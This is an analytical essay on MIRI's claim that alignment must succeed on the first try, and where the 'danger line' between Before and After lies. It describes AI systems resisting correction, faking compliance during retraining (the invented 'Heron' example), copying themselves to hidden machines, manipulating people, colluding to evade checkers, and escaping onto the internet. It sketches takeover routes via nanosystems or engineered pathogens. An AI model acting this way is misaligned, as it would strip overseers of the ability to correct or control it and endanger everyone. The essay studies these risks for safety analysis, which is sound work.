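# Where MIRI says AI becomes too dangerous to learn from failure, and whether that line can be tested

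## The claim that alignment must work on the first try

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argues that developers must solve this problem on the first try for sufficiently powerful AI. Below some level of capability, developers can watch a badly aligned system misbehave, work out what went wrong and build a better one. Above that level, MIRI argues, a badly aligned system would kill everyone. Largely because of this argument, MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most powerful systems. It has not specified the level of capability above which a failure would be fatal.

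### MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, he realised within about three years that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research turned to that. It took its present name in 2013. Around 2020 its leaders grew pessimistic about whether anyone's research, including their own, would succeed in time, and since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning governments and the public. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, was a software engineer at Google, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. He joined MIRI in 2014, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book that he and Yudkowsky published in September 2025.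 The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis.

"It" is artificial superintelligence, which MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines as AI that can "substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military ones. A program that beats everyone at chess, or even at mathematics, falls well short of this definition.

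MIRI's standard for successful alignment is lower than many readers assume. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability). In it, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful system that performed one world-changing engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof or for a perfect match with human values. He argues that present methods do not meet even this standard.

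MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* argues that current training methods cannot reliably give an AI a chosen goal, so a superintelligence would probably end up with a different one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control, so a misaligned system would have a reason to kill people who might switch it off or build a rival to it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response.

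### How engineering learns from failure

Engineers usually make things safe by finding out how they break. After a boiler bursts, investigators trace the cause, and the next boiler has a better valve. This method works only if someone survives the failure and the lesson applies to the next design. Even a terrible accident can meet both conditions. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that if a nuclear power plant explodes, people elsewhere can study what happened and do better next time.

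Machine learning relies on this method more than most fields do. Developers build a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then look for bad behaviour and train the system again. According to MIRI, today's chatbots are polite because of many such rounds.

Yudkowsky uses the history of neural networks to illustrate how long the search can take. Each artificial neuron applies a formula, called the activation function, to its input. For the field's first decades, most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that weaken the training signal as it passes back through many layers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. It is simpler and works much better, yet researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky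 supposes that alignment also has simple, effective methods like the ReLU, and he grants in *AGI Ruin* that people might well find them given a hundred years and unlimited retries. With a textbook from that future, he writes, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". He fears that developers will face the decisive test while their alignment methods are still the equivalent of sigmoids.

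### The claim in 2022 and in 2025

In the 2022 version, Yudkowsky writes of a "first critical try", meaning the first time someone runs an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone on Earth if it were misaligned. He says weaker systems can supply many kinds of information beforehand, but once the stronger systems are running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

Yudkowsky argues that one developer can't avert the danger by building only weak systems. He calls a system *passively safe* if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even when misaligned, and gives a sponge as an example. He compares a system beyond that range to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps it safe. By his estimate, two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and one company's harmless system would not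 stop them. He concludes that someone will run a dangerous system unless governments halt the whole field, as MIRI now recommends.

The 2025 book restates the claim in terms of two sets of conditions, which Yudkowsky and Soares call Before and After. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed. After, it must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed". An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, says that developers must align the AI Before, and that the alignment must then carry over to After, where they have never been able to test it thoroughly. The supplement refers to "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences", so the argument does not require a single dominant machine. Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a critical essay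 by the computer scientist and alignment researcher Boaz Barak. He wrote that people can observe their failures and learn from them Before, but that After, "failure kills the observer".

Yudkowsky has not moderated his view since. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, he said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligence. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that Irving signalled strong disagreement.

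### Three premises

MIRI has used several names for the point where Before ends and After begins. This report calls it the *danger line*. Past it, people could no longer survive a misaligned AI and correct it. The *no-retries claim* is that alignment must work the first time an AI is able to kill everyone, because nobody could correct a failure. This claim rests on three premises.

1. There is a danger line, and AI development on its present course will cross it.
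2. Failure past the line is final.
3. Success before the line does not assure success after it.

Finality is nearly true by definition, since a failure that people survived and corrected would not have happened past the line. It is uncertain whether any AI will ever get that far, but several of MIRI's critics partly concede the point. In the same discussion, Barak agrees that once AI models run deep in the world's infrastructure, all of them turning malicious at once could do damage "quite possibly up to an extinction level event". He thinks the world is unlikely to reach that point without first seeing, and learning from, a series of growing failures. He disputes the last premise, which concerns *transfer*, or whether alignment methods that work Before still work After.

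### Why transfer carries most of the pessimism

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get things right on the first sufficiently critical try. This is correct in one sense, since a bad first attempt would be only a setback if we had unlimited retries. But having only one try doesn't determine how likely that try is to fail. A team that could rehearse faithfully beforehand might have little to fear. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of space probes, which sometimes succeed the first time even though engineers can do very little for them after launch. The supplement credits these successes to robust tools and strong predictive theories. MIRI's step from "one try" to "almost certain death" therefore depends on the claim that rehearsals Before reveal too little about After. Yudkowsky acknowledges this a few items later in the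 same list, where he says "a huge amount of lethality" comes from the need for alignment to generalise far beyond the conditions of training.

His argument starts from how training works. Developers run a system, score its output and adjust the system to score better, which they cannot do if the output kills them. So all training must use systems that are still passively safe, and any good behaviour it produces must hold up under a large *distributional shift*, a change between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets.

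MIRI worries most about a change in the AI's own options. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a country that tests a man called Bob as mock dictator of a town before deciding whether to make him its real dictator. The townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so an honest Bob would behave the same way as a patient, ambitious one. An AI with no real chance of taking over is in the same position. Developers could try to fool it with a simulated opportunity, or read its internal states to predict what it would do with a real one. The supplement considers both approaches but says that each depends on a theory of AI cognition that nobody can fully test until the opportunity is real.

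Yudkowsky also argues from the order in which alignment problems appear. One such problem is an AI that deliberately behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if we know nothing else, we might guess that this is the median problem, so about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after the AI had begun to hide such things. The fraction is a placeholder with no measurement behind it. The order matters more, because developers may not notice a problem that arises after the AI has become competent at deception. They could try to provoke the late problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it successfully, and find a solution that also held for the real thing.

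The only precedent Yudkowsky offers is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, and for a very long time their behaviour served that end well enough. Then, late and quickly, people acquired technology, including contraception, that broke the link between what they wanted and what selection favoured. Yudkowsky calls this our one data point for an optimisation process producing general intelligence. A single data point is limited evidence, and natural selection was far cruder than the training of a neural network. MIRI itself describes deep learning as much less random than natural selection, though it holds that both find minimal, simple solutions first and build on them. The analogy shows that such a break can happen but gives little idea of how often it would.

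Good results from today's models do not settle the matter either, and MIRI is not alone in thinking so. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He also describes himself as very worried about future ones, which implies that he doubts present success will carry over.

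Sceptics can accept that Before and After differ but question whether the difference matters. One participant in the discussion under Barak's essay argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that an argument as abstract as Yudkowsky's cannot show that alignment is an exception. Another replied that a real chance of taking over would give an AI a reason to defect, but conceded that the two sides might just have different intuitions.

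Some of this disagreement arises because the premise can be read in two ways. As written, it means that success Before does not guarantee success After. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this, and given the stakes it may be reason enough for great caution. MIRI's forecast of 90 per cent or more depends on the stronger claim that methods which work Before will probably fail After. The arguments from training, from Bob and from the order of problems establish the weaker claim fairly well. They also make the stronger claim plausible, but how plausible depends on how much an AI changes as it crosses the line and how much of that change people can observe while they are still safe.

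The three premises don't define the danger line. It might be a degree of intelligence, a particular skill, or a balance of power between AI systems and the people and institutions opposing them, and each would need a different measurement. The premises also leave open where the line lies, which has become a pressing question. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). MIRI calls the point of no return difficult to predict. If every observation so far comes from Before, it is unclear what evidence could bear on what the line is or where it lies, and this difficulty led Barak to call the whole picture "anti empirical".

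## What MIRI has said marks the line

MIRI has described the danger line several times since 2022, for different purposes. The descriptions overlap, but an AI could fit one of them without fitting another.

### Five examples of a dangerous system

The most concrete description is a list in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky gives five examples of an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. Two of them mention a nanosystem, which is working machinery on the scale of molecules. He imagines an AI emailing DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribing or persuading someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. The factory builds artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this story as a lower bound on what a very powerful mind could do. He notes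 that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this less after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so. That success supports one step of the story but doesn't show whether anyone could build the factory.

Condition (a) is an AI that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has explicit permission to build one. It doesn't need to be good at hacking or deception, because its developers have already given it the means to build the system, and the only uncertainty is whether it will build what they intended.

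Condition (b) applies to an AI with the same engineering ability but no permission. The AI must also be able to reach the internet against its developers' wishes and pay a person to put the ingredients together. This takes more skills than (a), so an AI could meet (a) long before (b). Developers could therefore cross the line early by giving a capable system a dangerous job.

Condition (c) describes an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. This AI might be unable to kill everyone, but it is dangerous because its successor might be able to, and nobody could inspect the successor first. AI agents at OpenAI already broke out onto the internet in 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

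Condition (d) is an AI that can "treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them, authorised or not. Yudkowsky adds later in *AGI Ruin* that if an AI is much smarter than people, having somebody look at its outputs is probably enough of a channel. Every AI that anyone uses has such a channel, so in practice this condition depends only on how well the AI can manipulate people. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be very good at this, because human minds are complicated and we understand them poorly. He compares us to someone in the thirteenth century who studies the plans of an air conditioner and still can't see why the air comes out cold.

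An AI meets condition (e) if it can improve itself until it meets (b) or (d). Like the AI that builds its own successor, it counts as dangerous because of what it could become.

Yudkowsky ends the five conditions with "etcetera", so a developer who showed that a system met none of them would not have shown that it was safe. Any one of the conditions is enough. A reader who thinks molecular factories are a fantasy can reject the two conditions that mention them, but still has to deal with manipulation and self-improvement. In those conditions, Yudkowsky does not explain how an AI that can manipulate people, or build a smarter AI, gets from there to killing everyone. For this he relies on an earlier item in the list, where he says that a powerful enough mind with a moderately good channel to the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming abilities that do not depend on human infrastructure.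 Anyone who rejects that item has much less reason to accept the conditions that depend on it.

Most of the conditions combine what the AI can do with what it has access to. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he writes of a dangerous level of "intelligence*capability", where the asterisk appears to mean multiplication. Two copies of the same program could therefore fall on different sides of the line if only one had a laboratory.

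### Passively safe systems and pivotal tasks

Yudkowsky also describes systems below the line, which are passively safe because they are weak. In *AGI Ruin* he says that the builders of a useful system would have to run it where it "has the capability to kill everybody or make itself even more dangerous". So a system can stop being passively safe by gaining either capability, and it could gain the second before it is able to kill everybody.

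A system that stays passively safe does nothing to stop less careful developers, which Yudkowsky calls the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He argued in 2022 that to escape it, someone would have to use an AI for a *pivotal* task, a single large act that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the processors on which developers train and run AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it because it would take slightly more power than a pivotal task would need.

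He then claims that no passively safe AI could perform such a task. People cannot perform it unaided, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are, so the AI must work out something its operators were nowhere near working out themselves. An AI that could impose its plan on the whole world could also do harm on the same scale, because the same abilities can be used for either purpose. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The AI also could not learn the task by practising it, because people would notice after one or two failed attempts to destroy the world's GPUs.

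If this argument is right, AI stops being passively safe at a lower capability level than it would need to rescue anyone, so developers cannot do the rescue without crossing the danger line. The argument does not establish where either level lies. Its main support is that people have looked for a weak pivotal use and found none, along with Yudkowsky's remark that there is no reason why one should exist. A failed search by a fairly small group is some evidence, but not proof.

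Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who often disagrees with MIRI over strategy, quotes the claim and calls it correct in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). But he would rather reach the same outcome through a process shared by many actors than have one laboratory plan to do it alone, because that plan would create worse dynamics between laboratories and militaries. He admits that the shared process would require solving many coordination problems. If it worked, no single AI would need the power to burn all the GPUs. The worldwide halt that MIRI now recommends would also achieve the pivotal outcome without an AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

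### The two tests in the book

Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review of the 2025 book, quotes the book's definition of Before, which applies only to an AI that can neither kill everyone nor resist having its goals changed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe After only by the ability to kill everyone. Read literally, the two descriptions don't cover an AI that could protect its goals but could not kill everyone.

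In the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After* treats these as two abilities. It says that developers must align an AI before it is able to kill them "or, separately, to resist being aligned". MIRI's *The Problem* explains most clearly why the second ability matters. An AI will usually achieve less of its current goal if someone gives it a different one. A capable AI would therefore treat retraining as an obstacle, and if it became powerful before it had the right goal, it would try to keep the wrong one. MIRI has looked for a way around this, but Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that it found no consistent formula for an agent that would accept being switched off but would not try to make that happen.

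Some forms of resistance are more serious than others, though. An AI might notice that it is in training and give the answers its developers want, so that training doesn't change its real goal. Once somebody finds out, the developers can delete it. An AI that had copied itself to thousands of hidden computers would be much harder to get rid of. An AI that people couldn't stop, even if they knew all about it, would already have much of what it needed to take over. MIRI's phrase covers all these cases, which could occur years apart.

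MIRI says it doesn't know where the gap between Before and After lies. In a passage that Quirk quotes in full, it writes that the problem would look terrifying "even if we knew exactly where the gap between before and after lay", and even if it knew how much margin for error there was.

### Seeing the option

The supplement, which MIRI's communications team helped to assemble, also marks the line differently. *A Closer Look at Before and After* says that the AI developers can safely test "does not correctly perceive itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone", while the AI that has to be aligned already does. This line depends partly on what the AI believes. A few paragraphs earlier, the same page describes After as the conditions in which a superintelligence, or a set of them, could kill people if it preferred to, which depends only on power.

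An AI that could kill everyone would usually also believe it could, but either can be true without the other. An AI might mistakenly believe it had this power, and developers might even arrange this to see how it behaved. The supplement warns that they would then be learning about an AI that was "dumb enough to be fooled". Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one and understanding it in detail. An AI might also have the power without noticing, in which case it is still Before by the supplement's test but After by the book's.

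In the story of Bob, the mock dictator, only Bob's options change. When he becomes the country's real dictator, he is no cleverer than he was during his trial in the town and his character is the same, but he can now order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. The example shows that a test can mislead even when the mind being tested stays the same. The supplement goes on to say that an AI's mind might also change as it grows into a superintelligence or designs its successors. Bob's story has no counterpart to that.

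In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had put the decisive moment even later. He writes that an AI first considers takeover "for real" when it fully expects to defeat its creators and sees little to gain by waiting another month to become stronger. An AI could see a realistic option some time before that and sensibly not take it.

A participant in the discussion under Barak's essay, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, used invented numbers to work out what happens if an AI decides when to attempt a takeover by estimating its own chances. In the example, the estimate is accurate and rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI makes its attempt when the estimate reaches 23 per cent, on day 23. If the developer can trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, the attempt comes on day 18, when the real chance of success is 18 per cent, and with luck the developer can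 stop the AI and study it. The participant was not sure what the developer should do then. It would have to train the AI not to try even when its estimate was higher than 23 per cent, and the participant did not know how. The example also assumes that the AI cares only about taking over, as Barak objected. But it shows that when an AI acts depends on what it believes its chances are, which can differ from its real chances.

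### One AI or many

MIRI's wording allows for a group of AIs. In the discussion under Barak's essay, Yudkowsky complained that some audiences keep hearing his point as a claim about a single dominant machine. He does not expect rivalry between AIs to protect people. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines one AI that designs nanosystems and another that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the checker could verify that commitment, the two would act as a single agent.

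The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, works out the possibilities more carefully. He ties the first critical try to the first time AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four versions:

- In the unilateral version, one AI could take over without help from any other.
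- In the coordination version, a set of AIs could take over together, and would be able to coordinate if they tried.
- In the short-term correlation version, people would lose control if enough AIs sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- In the long-term correlation version, the same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible, and worth working towards, that no single AI will ever be able to take over, provided the rest of the world stays strong enough. It is harder to prevent a situation where several AIs could take over together, because the world will probably rely on some powerful AIs to hold others in check, and those AIs might jointly have enough power. Even then, he notes, they would need an unmonitored way to communicate, and they might lack one.

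The correlation versions fit the supplement's test badly. One AI might escape and start gathering resources in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere, without either knowing about the other. If people failed to contain enough of these escapes, they could end up powerless even though no AI had ever seen an option of killing everyone. A definition based on what AIs could do, together or separately, covers this case, but one based on what an AI perceives doesn't.

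### Threshold effects

MIRI also writes about thresholds in a different sense, which readers can easily mistake for the danger line. A *threshold effect* is a large change in outcome caused by a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity. MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* explains it with nuclear fission. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each free neutron leads to in a lump of uranium. Over a thousand generations, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a population of neutrons to about 1/23,000 of its original size, while a factor of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times larger. A little more uranium turns a reaction that would have died out into one that runs away, even though nothing new happens to any one atom when the factor passes 1.

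MIRI thinks something like this happened with intelligence. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering, and differs in gross anatomy mainly in being three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Yet only humans have been to the moon, so MIRI infers that there was at least one threshold along the way.

The comparison suggests that thresholds exist but gives little indication of where an AI would reach one. MIRI points out that a threefold or fourfold increase is small in AI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-4, released four years later, has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is more than a thousandfold increase, or about six successive triplings, and AI went through them without a change as dramatic as the step from chimpanzees to people. MIRI grants that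 recent advances have not taken AI "all the way", and says that getting there might take one more such increase, or an entirely new design and a decade of scientific work.

MIRI also doesn't know which ability to watch. The change in our ancestors might have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Language may not have the same effect in AI, which has had some knowledge of it from the start. AI might instead be missing long-term memory, continuous learning, or the ability to build smarter AIs, which could then build smarter ones still. MIRI writes, "We don't know how far AIs are from the thresholds."

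MIRI then says that thresholds do not matter very much to its main argument, which requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. This could happen slowly. Threshold effects still matter because they could leave little time. MIRI compares someone who waits for clearer signs to an observer who sees early hominids making fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon.

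So an AI could go through a threshold effect well before the danger line, becoming much more useful without becoming deadly. It could also reach the danger line by small steps, with no threshold effect. Whether small steps would let people correct their mistakes is a separate dispute. But a sudden jump would make alignment harder in one respect. Yudkowsky expects that many alignment problems would then appear at about the same time, before developers had experience with any of them.

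*The Problem* calls the point of no return "the threshold where ASI is achieved", ASI being artificial superintelligence. This is simpler than MIRI's other descriptions and does not quite match them. An AI that was mediocre at politics and war would not be a superintelligence by MIRI's definition, but it would still be dangerous under condition (a) if it had permission to build a nanosystem. The same essay says that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage "very quickly", which implies that it might not have one at first. Superintelligence is therefore better treated as a sign that the danger line is very close, or already past, than as a definition of the line.

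### Four lines

Taken together, these descriptions give four different lines that an AI might cross.

| Line | What is true of an AI past it | Where MIRI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to take over | It would succeed if it tried, alone or with other AIs | Conditions (a), (b) and (d) in *AGI Ruin*; the book's test of whether it could kill everyone |
| Ability to resist correction | Developers can no longer change its goals when they want to | The book's other test; *The Problem* |
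| Awareness of the option | It correctly believes that it could succeed | *A Closer Look at Before and After* |
| Runaway growth | It can make itself or a successor much more capable, in a process that feeds on itself | Conditions (c) and (e); MIRI's discussion of thresholds |

An AI could cross the line for resisting correction without crossing any of the others. Suppose a company trains an AI called Heron to defend computer networks, and training unintentionally gives it the goal of keeping the number of reported intrusions at zero, whatever the consequences. Heron can tell when its developers are retraining it and gives them the answers they are looking for, so retraining doesn't change its goal. But it cannot design weapons or improve itself, and it correctly judges that it would lose a fight with humanity.

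Suppose an engineer then compares logs and discovers the deception. The company can't repair Heron, but can delete it, return to an older system and publish what went wrong. Everyone is alive, and other developers have learned something. Heron's resistance to correction has made the failure worse, but the company can still try again.

Suppose instead that nobody looks at the logs. Over the next few years, governments and companies put copies of Heron in charge of power stations, hospital supplies and automated laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Heron's program has not changed, but the copies, acting together, could now kill everyone, so they have crossed the line for ability. No copy has a full list of what the others control, so they have not noticed this, and Heron is still Before by the supplement's test.

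At this point the company can no longer retry after a failure. The copies could learn what they control from a routine equipment inventory, and after that only their goals would keep them from making an attempt that would succeed. The company's earlier tests would also become unreliable, because they all tested an AI that saw no such option. Heron's awareness therefore bears on the premise about transfer. A failure would be final because of Heron's power, which Heron had before it knew about it. Heron never became more intelligent, so runaway growth played no part.

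An AI's present power is not quite the right measure either. A different AI could be designing better AIs, each of which designs a better one still, in a sealed laboratory where people can cut the electricity. It has crossed the line for runaway growth, but people can still stop it, study it and start again. If it has copied itself onto hacked machines that nobody can find, nobody can stop it. Its developers have then had their last chance to correct it, even though it may be weeks away from being able to kill anyone. Conditions (c) and (e) describe this kind of system, and Carlsmith allows for it by speaking of an AI that has, or can get, a decisive strategic advantage.

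The no-retries claim therefore needs the line for ability to take over, provided this includes any power the AI could gain before people could stop it. This matches the meaning of the danger line and explains why the book includes its second test. An AI that nobody could correct but that stayed too weak to kill everyone would be a lasting nuisance, and people could learn from it. If it could also keep gaining power, it would already be past the danger line.

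The line for ability is the hardest of the four to find by examining an AI in a laboratory. Developers can try to measure whether a system hides its goals, whether it recognises an opportunity, or how much it speeds up the design of its successor. But Heron crossed the line for ability when its customers connected it to more equipment, and no test of Heron's program alone would have detected the change. Carlsmith says more generally that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

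## Three ways a line can be unclear

Someone who calls MIRI's danger line vague might mean that MIRI hasn't said what the line is, that nobody knows where it lies, or that it has no exact position. MIRI could solve the first problem by choosing a definition. Finding where the line lies would require evidence, but evidence can't reveal an exact position if there isn't one.

### An old bridge

Suppose a sign on a town bridge reads "No large vehicles", and the council never said whether "large" means heavy, long or tall. A driver with a long, light trailer can't tell whether the ban applies, and measuring the trailer again won't help. The rule is undefined until the council picks a meaning.

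The bridge would also collapse under some load. The meaning of "collapse" is clear, but nobody knows how many tonnes it would take, so this line is defined but unlocated. Engineers can narrow the range by inspecting the steel. They could find the exact figure by loading the bridge until it collapsed, but that would destroy it.

Now suppose the council bans cyclists from the bridge whenever traffic is heavy. Three thousand cars an hour is heavy traffic and three is not, but it seems absurd that one extra car could turn light traffic into heavy traffic. The council could count every car and still not know how many trigger the ban, because "heavy traffic" has no exact cutoff.

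Philosophers call this puzzle the *sorites paradox*, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Enough of these steps lead to the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The same reasoning in reverse, starting from a million grains, leads to the conclusion that one grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end of the series and not at the other.

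The doubtful cases in the middle are *borderline cases*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two sorts. A relative borderline case is doubtful only because of how we are checking. For example, detectives sometimes couldn't tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. In an absolute borderline case, no possible method would settle the question. If we doubt whether a pile of sand is a heap, counting the grains more carefully won't help. Most theorists think this is because of what words mean, since nothing about how we use "heap" fixes a number of grains. A minority, called epistemicists, hold that "heap" does have an exact boundary but that we can never discover it.

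We can also mistake one kind of unclarity for another. A snake's tail begins where its ribs end, though someone who doesn't know this might think the tail has no definite starting point. Similarly, a line that looks blurred may just be one we haven't found yet, and someone who declares it blurred may stop looking too soon.

### Which kind is MIRI's line?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for rarely defining their concepts precisely and explaining them through allegories instead. The criticism is partly fair when applied to the danger line, which MIRI has described in at least four ways. But choosing one definition solves that problem, and the no-retries claim needs only the definition based on the ability to take over.

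Under that definition, most of the remaining uncertainty is like the engineers' uncertainty about the bridge. Whether a particular AI could defeat the people and institutions opposing it is a factual question. Better evidence would help answer it, but nobody can settle it by testing to destruction.

The definition is still somewhat unclear. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that any attempt at takeover succeeds with some probability, so there may be no specific point at which an AI becomes able to take over, just a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the one before. Suppose that five successive models would have a 1, 5, 20, 60 and 99 per cent chance of succeeding. Someone who knew all five figures would still not know which model was the first that "could" kill everyone, because the word "could" doesn't specify a probability.

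MIRI could stipulate a cutoff, just as a law might define a child as anyone under eighteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule like this departs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and that we judge it by qualities such as simplicity and usefulness, not its truth. Fifty per cent would be simple but not very useful, since few people would accept even a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

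The choice of cut-off matters less if the probability rises steeply. If a threshold effect raised it from 1 to 99 per cent in a single generation of models, every reasonable cut-off would put the line at that generation. If the probability rose over a decade, two people using different cut-offs could agree on every fact and still disagree by several years about when the line was crossed.

A blurred line can still separate very different things. The forum post *Where are the red lines for AI?* asks for the tipping point between harmless AIs, such as the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero, and a future AI that might threaten humanity's existence. That point is hard to locate, but the cases at either end are clear enough. A developer who argues that a new model must be safe because it is only slightly more capable than the last safe one is making the same mistake as someone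 who argues that adding one grain of sand can never make a heap. An alarmist could make the same mistake in reverse, starting from superintelligence and concluding, one small step at a time, that a pocket calculator is dangerous.

The blur is a problem for MIRI because the phrase "first critical try" suggests a single identifiable occasion, and there may be no fact about which of the five models above was the first try. MIRI can still say that alignment must already work by the time the chance of takeover is 99 per cent. How much people could learn from the models in between is a separate question about gradual progress.

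It is also unclear where the doubtful cases begin, just as we are as unsure when twilight starts as when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A cautious government that wanted to stop before the doubtful cases would therefore have to choose a point well inside the safe region and accept that it was somewhat arbitrary.

### The same AI in two worlds

Whether an AI could take over depends partly on what it would have to overcome, so no measurement of the AI alone can settle the question. Similarly, a twenty-tonne lorry might cross a new bridge safely but bring down an old one. A heap is different, because the number of grains largely determines whether something is one.

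Suppose an AI can design a deadly virus but has no laboratory. In one world, companies make any DNA sequence a customer orders, and hospitals have no plan for an epidemic. In another, every company screens its orders, governments test sewage for new diseases, and vaccine factories are ready. The same AI might succeed in the first world and fail in the second.

The line can therefore move after a model's release. Heron, the network-defence AI imagined earlier, became able to kill everyone when its customers connected it to more equipment. Better screening or more secure software would move the line the other way. Developers who test an AI on the day of its release learn what it can do under that day's conditions.

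A Lawfare review of the book separates the question of whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity from the question of how hard alignment is. It says Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle the first question and perhaps cannot. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects defences to fail because a powerful AI searches through options that people don't consider, so its opponents can't foresee everything they would have to block. This is a good reason to doubt that any fixed set of defences would hold against an AI far more intelligent than its opponents. It is a much weaker reason when the AI is only slightly more capable than they are, and in that case good defences could determine whether an attempt succeeds.

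### Carlsmith's four critical tries

A bridge can also fail in several ways. One lorry might be heavy enough to break it. Several lighter lorries might break it by crossing together, either in a planned convoy or just because the ferry had stopped running. Or lorries might cross one at a time for years and crack the steel faster than anyone repaired it.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties a critical try to the moment when people start to depend on AIs' choices, because they could no longer withstand the wrong one. Similarly, this moment comes at a different time for each of his four types of decisive strategic advantage.

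Carlsmith thinks a *unilateral* advantage, where one AI could take over alone, may never come. To prevent it, people would have to keep power widely spread, including the power that comes from AI, and keep improving their defences. This would be difficult if one AI could quickly copy or improve itself, or if it started far ahead of the others.

"One AI" can refer to many machines. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if, roughly, they are working towards the same result in the world. If every copy of Heron aims for no reported intrusions on any network, the copies are one agent and their advantage is unilateral. If each copy aims for this only on the network it guards, they are separate agents, and the danger depends on whether they act together.

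Carlsmith says AIs have a *coordination* advantage when a set of them could take over together. One AI acting alone counts as a special case, so the critical try for coordination can't come later than the unilateral one, and it might come much earlier. Preventing a unilateral takeover could bring the critical try for coordination closer if people relied on superintelligent AIs to protect their networks and supervise other AIs.

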